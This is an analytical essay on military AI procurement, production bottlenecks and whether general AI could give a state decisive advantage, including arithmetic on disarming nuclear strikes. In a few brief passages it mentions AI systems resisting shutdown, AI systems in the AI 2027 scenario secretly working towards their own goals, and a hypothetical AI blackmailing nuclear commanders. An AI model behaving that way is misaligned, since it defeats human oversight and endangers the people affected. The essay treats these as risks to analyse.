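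The tenfold rate looks demanding under Amdahl's law. To make the whole research process ten times faster, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of it, even if that part took no time. If sea trials and making new sensors took up 30% of the time and went no faster, research could become at most 3.3 times as fast. A tenfold rate would therefore require much faster experiments as well as cleverer scientists. AI could reduce the number of trials by picking better ones, but researchers disagree about how far this can go. Pruet and colleagues quote a Microsoft goal of compressing 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They contrast it with a warning from the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan that AI could slow science by making good predictions from flawed theories, which would lead researchers to keep those theories for longer.

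### Factories, materials and skilled labour

An army also has to make its new weapons in large numbers. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, argues that AGI would make intelligence plentiful but leave laboratories, test ranges and factories scarce. AI could design an excellent missile, but people would still have to refit the assembly line, obtain the materials and find skilled workers. General-purpose robots remain clumsy at many of these jobs. Lavelle relies more on reasoning than on data, but GAO's findings on immature technologies fit his view.

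In a long war, a factory that makes 500 missiles a month would produce 3,000 in 180 days, only about 5% of the number needed to fire one at each of 60,000 targets. If AI reduced the share of faulty missiles from 10% to 5%, output would rise by less than 6%, or about 170 missiles over the whole period. A second shift of trained workers might nearly double output, if suppliers could keep up.

Suppliers often can't keep up with faster printing. Divergent's printers may produce an airframe quickly, but a missile also needs an engine, a guidance system and a warhead, and CoAspire's supply chain covers 26 US states and two European countries. If the engine maker can deliver only 50 engines a month, printing more airframes than that produces airframes without engines. AI could find this shortage earlier, which might be more useful than a better missile design because a new engine plant can take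 years to build.

Research can sometimes remove a shortage of materials. Before the First World War, German chemists found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which reduced the country's dependence on imported saltpetre for explosives. Pruet and colleagues point to current efforts to use AI to find substitutes for rare earths. But the first large ammonia plant did not open until 1913, four years after Fritz Haber demonstrated the process in the laboratory. If an AI discovered a substitute at the start of a war, it might not affect production until the war was over.

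Peacetime preparation is therefore important. Lavelle recommends that governments buy steady quantities of cheap, short-lived weapons, which would keep factories open and give them practice in switching designs. Printers and robots that can switch between parts without new tooling would also help, and narrow software can run them. Simple designs also make mass production cheaper. Trimble's *Fresh Approach Ushers In New Era For Mass-Produced Cruise Missiles* reports that CoAspire aimed for a price of roughly $300,000 per missile.

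### Civilian models and narrow weapons

General models probably add little to forecasting demand for parts, predicting breakdowns or choosing routes. They could add much more to research and engineering, where the work keeps changing and much of it is reading and programming. In production, they could help find shortages and adapt designs to the parts available, but the supply of machines and workers would still limit output.

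A state wouldn't need a general model built for the military for most of this work. An engineer at an arms company can use a commercial agent to write simulation code, compare materials and plan tests for a missile whose guidance software is entirely narrow. Civilian investment pays for much of the progress. Pruet and colleagues put private AI investment in the United States at over $100 billion in 2024, compared with about $140 billion for all the Pentagon's research, development and testing in 2025. They also note that models tend to improve at mathematics, programming and writing together, so a civilian model is likely to become better at weapons research too.

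Classified work is an exception. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres, and that secure computing is one of its biggest challenges. The Pentagon is asking Congress to pay for government-owned data centres under a programme called AI Arsenal. Until it has enough of these centres, civilian models will help most with unclassified work, such as commercial components, materials and factory planning.

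A rule allowing only narrow AI in fielded systems would still let arms companies use general civilian AI to develop those systems. It would favour a state with strong AI companies over one without them, even if both fielded equally narrow weapons. Extending the limit to development would mean regulating ordinary programming assistants whenever an arms company used them.

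## What the United States and China buy

Contracts are one sign of which AI applications governments expect to be useful. A defence ministry sees the results of its own secret tests and exercises, so its spending may reflect evidence that outsiders lack.

It may also reflect effective selling by AI companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four US agencies, including the Pentagon. In some cases, companies had offered AI to agencies that had no specific requirement for it. Officials reported trouble finding experts to assess bids and understanding what AI would cost. None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases.

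Prices are also a poor guide to how much military value officials expect. Industry reportedly invested over $250 billion in AI in 2024, according to GAO. Companies build general models mainly for civilian customers, so an armed force can rent one for a tiny fraction of what it cost to develop. A cheap contract might bring a large military benefit, or officials might expect little from it. Public records also leave out secret purchases.

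### Maven's contracts

Google worked on Project Maven, which began in 2017, but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir later supplied the Maven Smart System, the composite platform that grew out of the project.

In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract to take the platform from trials into regular use. The contract covered thousands of users at five major commands and on the Joint Staff, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). Palantir was also to integrate other companies' AI, which probably made it easier to add language models later without replacing the platform.

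The Pentagon raised the ceiling on the Maven contract, the most the government may spend, to more than $1 billion in 2025, as Harper reports. Actual spending can be much lower. The number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September. James Mazol, the research official, linked this growth to the Iran war and said everybody wanted the system once they saw its power. But the department was also extending Maven to all the commands and the National Guard Bureau, so some of the new users may have received accounts without asking for them.

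In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. A program of record has its own place in the Pentagon's long-term budget, so it is harder to cancel than an experiment. Harper described the order eight days before the deadline but did not report that officials had carried it out. A Pentagon press release in November listed Maven among the department's "digital programs", which doesn't show whether it had become a program of record.

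### Contracts for general models

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to develop agents for national security work, under contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon did not name the missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*), though it had earlier shown interest in using AI for intelligence analysis, campaigning and logistics. This brought Google back into a prominent military AI programme seven years after it decided to leave Maven.

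These contracts look more like a bet than a purchase of proven equipment. OpenAI's contract was for prototypes and was expected to be completed in July 2026, according to afn.by's *OpenAI получила от Пентагона контракт на $200 млн*. Paying four companies to explore the same broad field makes sense for a buyer that expects general models to be useful but doesn't yet know which one will be, or for what.

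The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 called for an "AI-first" force and set up seven lead projects, including GenAI.mil and Agent Network, which is meant to develop agents for managing battles. According to GAO, the strategy also directed the department to use models without company restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. In a speech that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reported. The strategy and the speech show how much Pentagon leaders fear falling behind, but they could have that fear without good evidence that agents work.

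### GenAI.mil in daily use

The Pentagon opened its GenAI.mil portal in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, intending it for more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. By July 2026, more than half that many people had used it. The portal's models may handle sensitive information only if it is unclassified. The military version of ChatGPT supports document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to Vincent.

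The number of users is a poor measure of how much the models help. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official says that staff must run a piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. Such orders raise the number of users whether or not the work improves.

Another official estimated that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing connections, saying that GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox, other programs could not call its models, and the official could not build agents with it. Some units evidently had more access, since in July the Pentagon's GenAI task force was teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents. If the official is right about the cause, connecting the existing models to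 the systems where people work would help more than buying a better model.

### What the Pentagon's AI projects do

The Pentagon had 378 reported AI uses in February 2026. C4ISRNet's *Hundreds of AI projects underway as Defense Department eyes future combat* (2022) reported more than 685 projects four years earlier, at least 232 of them in the Army. The two lists probably counted different things, since military AI is unlikely to have shrunk by almost half while the Pentagon was promoting it everywhere.

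Most everyday uses seem to be narrow. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* says the Pentagon generally uses "AI" to mean software that analyses large datasets, recognises patterns, makes predictions or automates routine tasks. Its examples include predictive maintenance and matching people's skills to jobs.

GAO's October 2026 report examined ten projects more closely. The Azerbaijani news agency Report describes seven of them, and Vesti, a Russian state outlet, published nearly the same summary, crediting the news agency RIA Novosti. The classifications below are based on those short descriptions, so a closer look at the software could change some of them.

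| Project | What the AI does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Army XM30 infantry fighting vehicle | Finds and tracks enemy drones | Narrow |
| Navy uncrewed vessels | Recognises targets | Narrow |
| Intelligence imagery | Finds military objects in satellite images and video | Narrow |
| Space Force surveillance | Tells disguised weapons from space debris | Narrow |
| Special Operations Command's CHAOS | Lets air and sea drones from different makers work together | Probably composite |
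| Cyber Command, with Johns Hopkins University | Combines agents, several data sources and a language-model interface | Composite |
| Marine Corps agent network | Helps battalions and smaller units make decisions | General |

GAO's sample would include as many narrow systems as general ones even if the other three projects all used general models. The Pentagon is buying narrow AI to recognise things and general AI to help staff combine information and decide what to do. This division of work seems sensible given the evidence on targeting and planning.

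The Marine Corps project is an exception to the idea that general AI belongs in headquarters. Its agents are meant to help units that have lost contact with their commanders. The agents would have to run on computers the unit carries, which rules out the largest models. A small model may give worse advice when nobody senior is available to correct it.

The Army is also investing heavily in specialized autonomy. It has paid for exercises with an uncrewed Black Hawk helicopter that may eventually carry up to 8,000 pounds of cargo. In November 2026 the aircraft avoided obstacles, assessed landing sites and accepted new orders in flight, according to the manufacturer's account in Soldier Systems' *Near Earth Autonomy Demonstrates Hazard Avoidance and Adaptive Mission Execution* (2026). The aircraft's software plans and flies missions but does not have to write reports or search archives. The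 Army also plans to test autonomous artillery, reconnaissance and supply units across its five corps.

Labels make it harder to track spending on specialized and general AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* counts DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge as agentic AI, although one of the seven finalists relied mainly on fuzzing, an older technique. The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office on 18 November 2026, but its existing programmes and partnerships were to continue, according to the press release that Soldier Systems reposted, so its spending under the new name can't all be counted as spending on general AI.

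A contract also doesn't mean a system has passed careful tests. Six of the ten project officials told GAO that their teams had identified risks in operational use, and four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division that promotes those principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were still incomplete in April. It also reports that a council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because the staff were busy with guidance on generative AI.

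### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's experience with Anthropic shows one drawback of depending on a general model. The company's Claude models were already part of many military systems, including Maven, when the two sides began to disagree over permitted uses. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the software for "all lawful purposes".

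Around the start of March 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. At about the same time, US forces were starting a war with Iran with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district judge called the designation "illegal and baseless", as Vincent reported. In September, a second case under a different law was still before an appeals court, and the Pentagon was still removing the products.

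Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by 10 September. Maven had switched months earlier. Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that Maven users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. These are the impressions of an official on one side of a lawsuit. A controlled comparison of the models on the same intelligence would be much more informative.

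Michael also said that relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, since another company could take the lead in any month. Axios (2026) reports that Cyber Command is using its first dedicated AI budget partly to build systems that let operators switch models. This reduces dependence on one company, but somebody still has to test each new model and adapt the instructions that worked with the old one.

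A supplier can also leave a narrow project, as Google did with Maven, but a dispute over a general model can disrupt more tasks. Anthropic objected to two kinds of use, and the Pentagon removed the company's models from all uses, including summarising reports. If the Pentagon had bought a separate narrow system for each task, a dispute over autonomous weapons need not have affected its intelligence archive.

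General models may still be quicker to replace than specialized ones. A new supplier of an image detector has to train and test it first, while a second language model can attempt the same summaries immediately with almost the same instructions. The Pentagon could benefit from this because several American companies offered strong models and accepted its terms. A state with only one suitable supplier would have had to accept that supplier's terms, use a weaker model or do without.

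The Pentagon could stop using Anthropic's models in its own systems, but it still had to prepare for attacks by models with the same abilities. In May, Michael said the government needed to examine what Anthropic's Mythos could do to government systems, rural hospitals and water plants, so that defenders could patch them before adversaries had similar tools. He also expected such agents to become more standard (Defense One, 2026).

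### How the sums compare

The public figures allow only a rough comparison because most are maximums and some cover different periods.

| Type of purchase | Example | Published sum |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting platform | Maven Smart System, original 2024 contract | $480 million over five years |
| Targeting platform | Maven Smart System, after the 2025 increase | More than $1 billion |
| General models | Four developers, July 2025 | Up to $800 million in total |
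| Computing | AI Arsenal, the government-owned data centres the Pentagon wants | Request before Congress |
| Weapons | Guidance software in drones and missiles | Usually part of the weapon's price |

The Pentagon's contract ceilings for Maven and for the four model developers are similar in total, but the yearly rates differ more. Palantir's original contract averaged $96 million a year, while OpenAI's allowed up to $200 million in about 13 months. If Maven's higher ceiling still covers five years, it permits a little over $200 million a year, about as much as OpenAI's contract alone. The Pentagon was therefore ready to spend quickly on general models when their military value was still uncertain, but the ceilings do not show how much it spent.

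The comparison also depends on what counts as the price of a general model. The four developers' contracts pay for new workflows, while Maven's price includes software, data connections and support for thousands of users. Some of Maven's budget may also pay for language models. Spending on a platform that combines both kinds of AI therefore can't be classified entirely as specialized or general.

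Cheap weapons can have a large military effect. The Ukrainian terminal guidance kits described earlier cost $50 to $100 each. Fitting a million drones with the $100 version would cost $100 million, half the maximum value of one frontier developer's contract. An American kit would probably cost more, but narrow AI's share of spending could still be much smaller than its share of the military benefit.

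Computing is also difficult to classify, because the same processors could train an image detector on classified pictures and then run a language model. According to Mazol, the Pentagon wants secure computing in government-owned data centres, in its priority regions and in containers for troops in the field. A large order for processors would be evidence that the Pentagon expects to use a lot of AI, but it wouldn't show which kind.

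### China's doctrine and purchases

It is harder to tell how China divides its money, because the country does not publish a breakdown of military AI spending and public tenders leave out secret work. Dollar figures would also be hard to interpret, since Chinese engineers often cost less than American ones and the same spending could buy more labour in China.

Chinese official writing calls the coming form of war "intelligentized" warfare. It would follow "informatized" warfare, in which networks connect sensors, commanders and weapons. In an intelligentized force, AI would also help operate uncrewed weapons, interpret information and make decisions. China's 2019 defence white paper described this kind of warfare as on the horizon, three years before ChatGPT appeared. The idea therefore did not originally depend on language models, and China could pursue much of it with image detectors, drone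 swarms and planning software.

General models have since become easy to add. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes models that anyone can download, so a military unit could run one on computers it already owns without signing a contract for the model. Counting contracts would then understate the use of general AI. Counting tenders that name DeepSeek could overstate it if suppliers had only added a popular model to an ordinary database product. To tell whether a tender reflects real use, an analyst would need to know what the buyer wanted the model to do and whether anyone used it after delivery.

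Chinese military researchers have also reportedly used American models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, to train defence AI, according to C4ISRNet's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026). One way to do this is to have a general model label thousands of examples and then train a smaller, specialized model on the labels. The finished weapon might contain only specialized AI, and spending records might list the general model as a software subscription or omit it.

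The United States could also use Chinese models. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that Novotny, Cyber Command's first AI officer, said the command's flexibility in choosing models extends to those developed outside the United States. He did not say that the command was using Chinese models. If it used them, it would have to check them for hidden flaws, but it could run an open model on its own computers without the developer's permission.

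## Whether decisive advantage requires general AI

The Pentagon has signed large contracts for general models whose military value is still uncertain. Fear may partly explain these contracts, because several writers argue that general AI could give one country a decisive advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival. No AI system now in use comes close to providing such an advantage, so their argument depends on what future systems could do.

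### The argument in four steps

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the boldest version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, tells a similar story in a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

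1. AI automates research. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones.
2. Progress compresses. He thinks that a century of military progress could then take less than a decade. Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI use a milder example, tenfold faster progress in undersea sensing.
3. A small lead grows, because the country with the best AI also improves its AI fastest. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders conclude that small differences in AI today will mean critical gaps in military capability tomorrow.
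4. New weapons or defences overcome nuclear deterrence. Aschenbrenner believes a lead of a couple of years would be enough for this, and possibly a few months.

Each step depends on the ones before it. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the earlier steps, the whole argument would have a 24% chance.

Mitre told the US Senate about a wider set of dangers, which he and his RAND colleague Joel Predd call the five hard national security problems of AGI. They present these as possibilities to plan for rather than forecasts. James Fearon assesses all five in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues.

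| Problem | Example | Fearon's view |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden "wonder weapons" | A cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to strike back in kind | Too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race |
| Shifts in the balance of power | Hiding becomes harder than finding, or numbers beat precision | Too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race |
| Nonexperts able to build weapons of mass destruction | A model explains each step to a terrorist | Deserves more attention |
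| AI systems that act on their own | A system resists being shut down | No considered view |
| Instability | A state misjudges its rival's progress and attacks | Deserves somewhat more attention |

Only the first two problems could give a state a decisive advantage. The others could make every state less safe, including the one with the best AI.

### The authors' interests

Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside his essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. A course page at Aalborg University puts the fund at over $1.5 billion. He could profit if investors came to share his view. Pruet and his co-authors work for OpenAI, which sells general models, though their paper stresses uncertainty and avoids predictions.

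Other cases are less clear. Kokotajlo gave up millions of dollars in OpenAI equity when he left the company in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative takes gifts from philanthropies such as Open Philanthropy and Longview, which also fund work on the dangers of AI. But the initiative also helped commission Fearon's sceptical chapter, and RAND denies that donors influence its findings.

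*Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) counts Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk among the "sprinters", who expect AGI soon and think the first country to get it will keep its lead. Webster points out that all three stand to gain from a race. But he warns against dismissing their view for that reason, because some national security experts share it on technical grounds and AI has repeatedly advanced faster than experts forecast.

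### Faster AI research and faster weapons research

*AI 2027* illustrates how a large workforce of automated researchers can produce a relatively small increase in the pace of AI progress. In March 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an AI programmer, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Yet the company's algorithms improve only four times as fast as before, because extra programmers bring diminishing returns. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and more computing power for the rest, so the overall pace only roughly doubles.

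By September, 300,000 copies of a better system are thinking about 50 times as fast as people, and algorithms improve about 50 times as fast. The main limit is now computing power for experiments. *AI 2027* calls the fourfold figure an uncertain best guess. According to a note added in November 2025, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI when they published, but their median estimates were later.

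These multipliers apply to AI research, where an experiment is a program running on a computer. Weapons research also needs prototypes and test ranges, so it would speed up less. Aschenbrenner replies that robots would take over the physical work too. In the scenario, new factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The argument therefore depends on a second breakthrough, in robotics, and AI's skill at programming is weak evidence that this would follow within a year or two.

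Aschenbrenner accepts that unknown frictions could slow everything down, but argues that a state doesn't need godlike technology to win. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, where he credits the Coalition's victory to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The Coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost over 3,000 tanks. If Biddle is right that Iraqi mistakes were essential to that result, the same lead would give a smaller advantage against a skilled enemy. The war also provides no evidence about how such a lead would work against a nuclear-armed enemy.

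### Whether a small lead would grow

In August 2027 of the scenario, AI makes American AI research 25 times as fast as it would be without AI, and Chinese research 10 times as fast. If those rates held for four months, the United States would make 100 months' worth of progress at the pace without AI, and China would make 40. The gap would widen by 60 months' worth of progress, which China would need six months to make up at its own rate.

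Copying could close the gap sooner. Aschenbrenner himself thinks security at American AI companies is so weak that China could easily steal their key algorithms, and in *AI 2027* China steals a complete model. An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, puts the American lead in frontier models at two to three months, down from more than a year, despite US export controls on chips, but does not explain how the lead was measured. AISI's comparison of open and closed models on cyber tasks found a gap of four to seven months. These figures describe a period before AI did most AI research, so they don't rule out a widening gap later.

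Pruet and colleagues think much depends on whether AI's abilities improve gradually or abruptly as computing power grows. A state a few months behind has slightly worse tools if abilities improve gradually, but may lack an important ability altogether if they jump at some threshold. Because frontier models tend to improve at many tasks at once, the first group to pass one threshold would probably be the first to pass others.

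*AI 2027* offers an imperfect counterexample. In one of its two endings, the United States is three months ahead of its rival by November 2027 and expects to win the arms race. Two years later, both countries are "bristling with new weapons", including missile interceptors and missiles that are harder to intercept, and they make a deal. The AI systems on both sides have secretly been working towards their own goals, so the ending doesn't clearly show how much a lead is worth. Still, even with very rapid AI progress, the leader in this scenario does not simply disarm its rival.

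### Planning depth

A lead in planning could suddenly become important. Pruet and colleagues define a planning horizon as how many successive decisions ahead a planner can reliably judge the consequences. A trap, such as the forward fuel port that the enemy later closes, catches only planners whose horizon is too short, so seeing one decision further can be enough to avoid it. The side that sees further can also set traps on purpose, and AI could make them easy to set.

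However, a longer horizon is expensive. With b options at each decision, the number of possible sequences of d decisions is

b^d

If each decision has 10 options, a planner that checks every sequence needs ten times the computing power to look one decision further ahead. A state with 1,000 times its rival's computing power would look only three decisions further ahead. A good planner can look further by ignoring most bad options. If it considers only three options per decision, ten times the computing power lets it look about two decisions further ahead.

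More computing power also can't supply missing information. A planner that predicts each step correctly 90% of the time will get all the steps of a ten-step plan right only 35% of the time. An enemy can make prediction harder by acting randomly. If a general picks one of three roads by rolling a die, even the best forecaster has only a one-in-three chance of guessing the road before the order goes out.

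Narrow programs already plan deeply in chess and Go, where the rules are fixed. In a military campaign, a planner first has to work out which moves are possible, and this favours a general system. Pruet and colleagues give no measurements of planning depth in real campaigns, so it is hard to say whether a jump in how deeply AI can plan them is likely.

### The limits of intelligence and speed in war

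Weisiger argues that even a perfect intelligence would often lose, because competent enemies avoid being predictable. Germany's successful plan for defeating France in 1940 was a gamble. If French and British commanders had understood it sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they could have surrounded the German army. An AGI might find the best available plan, but that plan could still fail.

In ground combat, defenders spread out, hide and give up territory to gain time. An attacker with a very good simulation could find the route through such a defence with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy. Weisiger also expects a new military AGI to have blind spots, as today's models do, and enemies would look for them.

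The advantage from speed is also limited. Modern firepower destroys equipment so quickly that a force with excellent drone swarms would need a constant supply of new drones. Weisiger adds that armies could gain many of the benefits of speed well before AGI. Narrow programs can already steer a drone or classify a radar signal faster than a person, so a more general system has less room to improve speed in these tasks.

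Fearon expects AI to help defenders more on the whole, since attackers have to cross open ground covered by better sensors and weapons. The exception he takes most seriously is a one-sided advantage in cyber operations. A state that could find every intrusion into its own networks while disabling the enemy's sensors and communications might gain a great deal for a short time. If both sides doubted their networks, he thinks the effect could slightly favor peace, because neither could trust a complicated attack to work.

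A state can also win the fighting and still be unable to impose its terms. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not establish the governments it wanted. Weisiger suspects that AI propaganda would not solve this problem, and that it might harden resistance if people came to believe every conciliatory message was produced by the enemy.

### Invention and adoption

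The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise more by spreading a general technology, such as electricity, through their economies than by inventing it first. Mitre, citing Michael Horowitz, similarly told senators that the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more for armed forces than being first to a breakthrough. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that a military unable to adopt new technology is like a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

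Slow adoption can cancel a short lead. The Cipher Brief reports that the US military can take over a year to certify a supplier and its model. If the United States develops a model three months before China but needs 12 months to field it, and China needs six, Chinese forces will have the capability three months before US forces.

Webster recommends planning for a long contest over adoption, which the people he calls "marathoners" expect, while staying ready for a sprint. In August 2025, he judged that AGI was unlikely in the near term. General agents have since become much better at cyber operations, which makes readiness for a sprint more important.

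The argument that military advantage depends on adoption is strongest where thousands of units have to change how they work, as with a new drone or planning system. It is much weaker for a secret cyber weapon or a way to break codes, because a small team could use either without retraining an army. Capable agents might also speed up adoption by writing the software that connects a new model to old equipment, although they couldn't make commanders trust the model.

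### Destroying 200 nuclear weapons

Even a very large conventional lead would not be decisive against a country that could still destroy the winner's cities. Fearon extends this argument to economic growth. A country that AGI made several times richer could afford a far larger army, but it still could not safely invade a nuclear power. To avoid retaliation, it would need a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence.

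Suppose that a country has 200 nuclear weapons and that an attack destroys each one with probability p, independently of the others. The average number that survive is 200(1 − p), and the chance that none survives is

p²⁰⁰

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | Less than one in a billion |
| 0.99 | 2 | 13% |
| 0.999 | 0.2 | 82% |
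| 0.9995 | 0.1 | 90% |

A 99% success rate would be extraordinary for any weapon, but it would leave two of the target's nuclear weapons intact on average, with a 32% chance of three or more. To have a 90% chance of destroying every weapon, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.95% against each, which still leaves a 10% chance that at least one survives and could hit a city.

The attacker would also have to know that its success rate was this high. To be 95% confident of a failure rate below 0.05%, it would need about 6,000 realistic trials without a failure. It could test individual missiles and sensors but not rehearse an attack on another country's whole arsenal.

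### When one discovery finds them all

This calculation assumes that each weapon's survival is independent of the others'. A breakthrough in sensing would invalidate that assumption, because a method that can find one submarine can probably find others of the same type. In the table below, each weapon still has a 99% chance of being destroyed.

| What decides the outcome | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | If the attack fails |
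|---|---|---|---|
| 200 separate attacks | 2 | 13% | Usually one to five weapons survive |
| Attacks on five submarines with 40 weapons each | 2 | 95% | Usually 40 survive |
| Whether one sensing method works | 2 | 99% | All 200 survive |

The attacker's chance of complete success rises from 13% to 99%, although the average number of surviving weapons stays the same. Putting many weapons on a few submarines has a similar effect. This seriously weakens any argument that relies only on the number of weapons an attacker must destroy. But the attacker now also risks facing a complete arsenal if the method fails.

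Fearon rests much of his case on the impossibility of realistic tests. He is right that a navy couldn't realistically test the whole attack, but it could test its tracking in peacetime. It could follow submarines for months and check its estimates when the submarines return to port. If it predicted every return correctly for several years, its leaders would have good reason to trust the tracking. They still wouldn't know whether they could sink every submarine within the same few minutes.

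Keeping different kinds of weapons is the best protection against all of them failing at once. A sensor that finds submarines cannot locate a truck in a forest or stop a bomber in flight. Fearon's colleague Andrew Lim suggests that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could each put missile submarines in a large lake, such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai, beyond the reach of enemy submarine hunters.

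### Decoys, movement and untested plans

Decoys can defeat an attacker even if its weapons never miss. If 200 launchers are hidden among 800 convincing decoys and the attacker has 600 warheads, it can destroy 600 of the 1,000 objects, and on average 80 launchers survive.

Movement makes targeting harder still. A truck that drives at 60 km/h during a missile's 30-minute flight could end up anywhere within 30 km of where it started. If each warhead destroys trucks within 3 km, covering that area takes at least 100 warheads for one truck, though fewer if the truck keeps to roads. Tracking the truck continuously and redirecting the missile in flight would remove most of this protection.

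Edward Geist of RAND, whose work Fearon draws on, argues that finding every launcher by combining reports from many sensors may be too complex for any computer. A good approximate answer is enough for ordinary targeting but not for a disarming strike, so computational limits protect nuclear weapons more than they protect tanks.

AI could improve the simulations behind an attack plan, but leaders would have trouble telling whether a simulation was right. Suppose a simulation predicts a 95% chance of complete success, but the president thinks there is a 30% chance that it has missed something that would ruin the plan. Taking both into account, the chance of success is about two in three. A more detailed simulation might raise the 95% without reducing the president's doubt.

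A cyberattack on nuclear command systems could stop the order to launch without the attacker having to find the weapons. Fearon argues that the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered. The defender can also isolate its systems more strictly and authenticate orders with random codes printed on paper. Fearon's main exception is an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in the command system, and he admits he has no answer to it.

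The strongest reply to Fearon is that countermeasures take time. Adding decoys or sending more submarines to sea could take weeks or months, but developing a new kind of weapon takes far longer. Russia developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop, apparently in part because the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, but President Putin didn't announce it until 2018. If a century of progress took place in a decade, a response that took 16 years would come too late.

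A state could also gain from being able to launch an imperfect first strike, even if it never launched one. If both sides believed that only two of the defender's 200 weapons would survive, the defender would risk destruction in a war while the attacker would risk losing two cities. That could give the attacker an edge in a crisis over something it cared about. Fearon doubts that many leaders would see a first strike as worth the risk, and worries more that each side in a crisis might fear the other was about to attack.

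### Missile defence

Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99%. That rate is excellent against conventional weapons, but if the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, three would still have got through on average, and the chance of stopping all 300 would have been about 5%.

He expects robot factories to overcome this by building thousands of interceptors for each missile. If four interceptors each had an 80% chance of hitting a missile and their errors were independent, all four would miss only 0.16% of the time. But a decoy that fools the radar guiding all four could make them all miss. Missiles that change course unpredictably are also harder to intercept, and a rival could instead deliver a weapon by ship or smuggle it across the border. Fearon notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

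Fearon discusses first strikes and missile defence separately, but an attacker that combined them would do better. If 1% of weapons survived the strike and the defence stopped 90% of those, each original weapon would have a 0.1% chance of getting through. The chance that none of 200 weapons got through would rise from 13% with the strike alone to 82% with both. Two imperfect systems could therefore come much closer to disarming a rival than either could alone, though the attacker would still have about a one-in-five chance of suffering at least one nuclear explosion.

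### Whether a narrow breakthrough could be enough

Decisive advantage does not strictly require AGI, but it does require a way to counter every kind of weapon that a rival could use to retaliate. Specialized technology might provide this against a small arsenal. Britain, for example, keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, normally with only one on patrol. A reliable way to track that submarine would by itself come close to disarming Britain. Russia and the United States also have bombers and land-based missiles, so the same tracking method would be far less decisive against them.

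*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which perhaps a few thousand undersea drones each find and follow an enemy submarine, ready to attack together. Following a submarine is a narrow task. The harder problem may be energy, because a drone needs roughly eight times the power to travel twice as fast, and a nuclear submarine can keep moving for months. A better classifier wouldn't solve that problem, but faster battery research might.

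A breakthrough in missile defence would be easier for a rival to detect and respond to. The system would need many interceptors, radars and tests, which the rival could observe by satellite for years before the system was ready.

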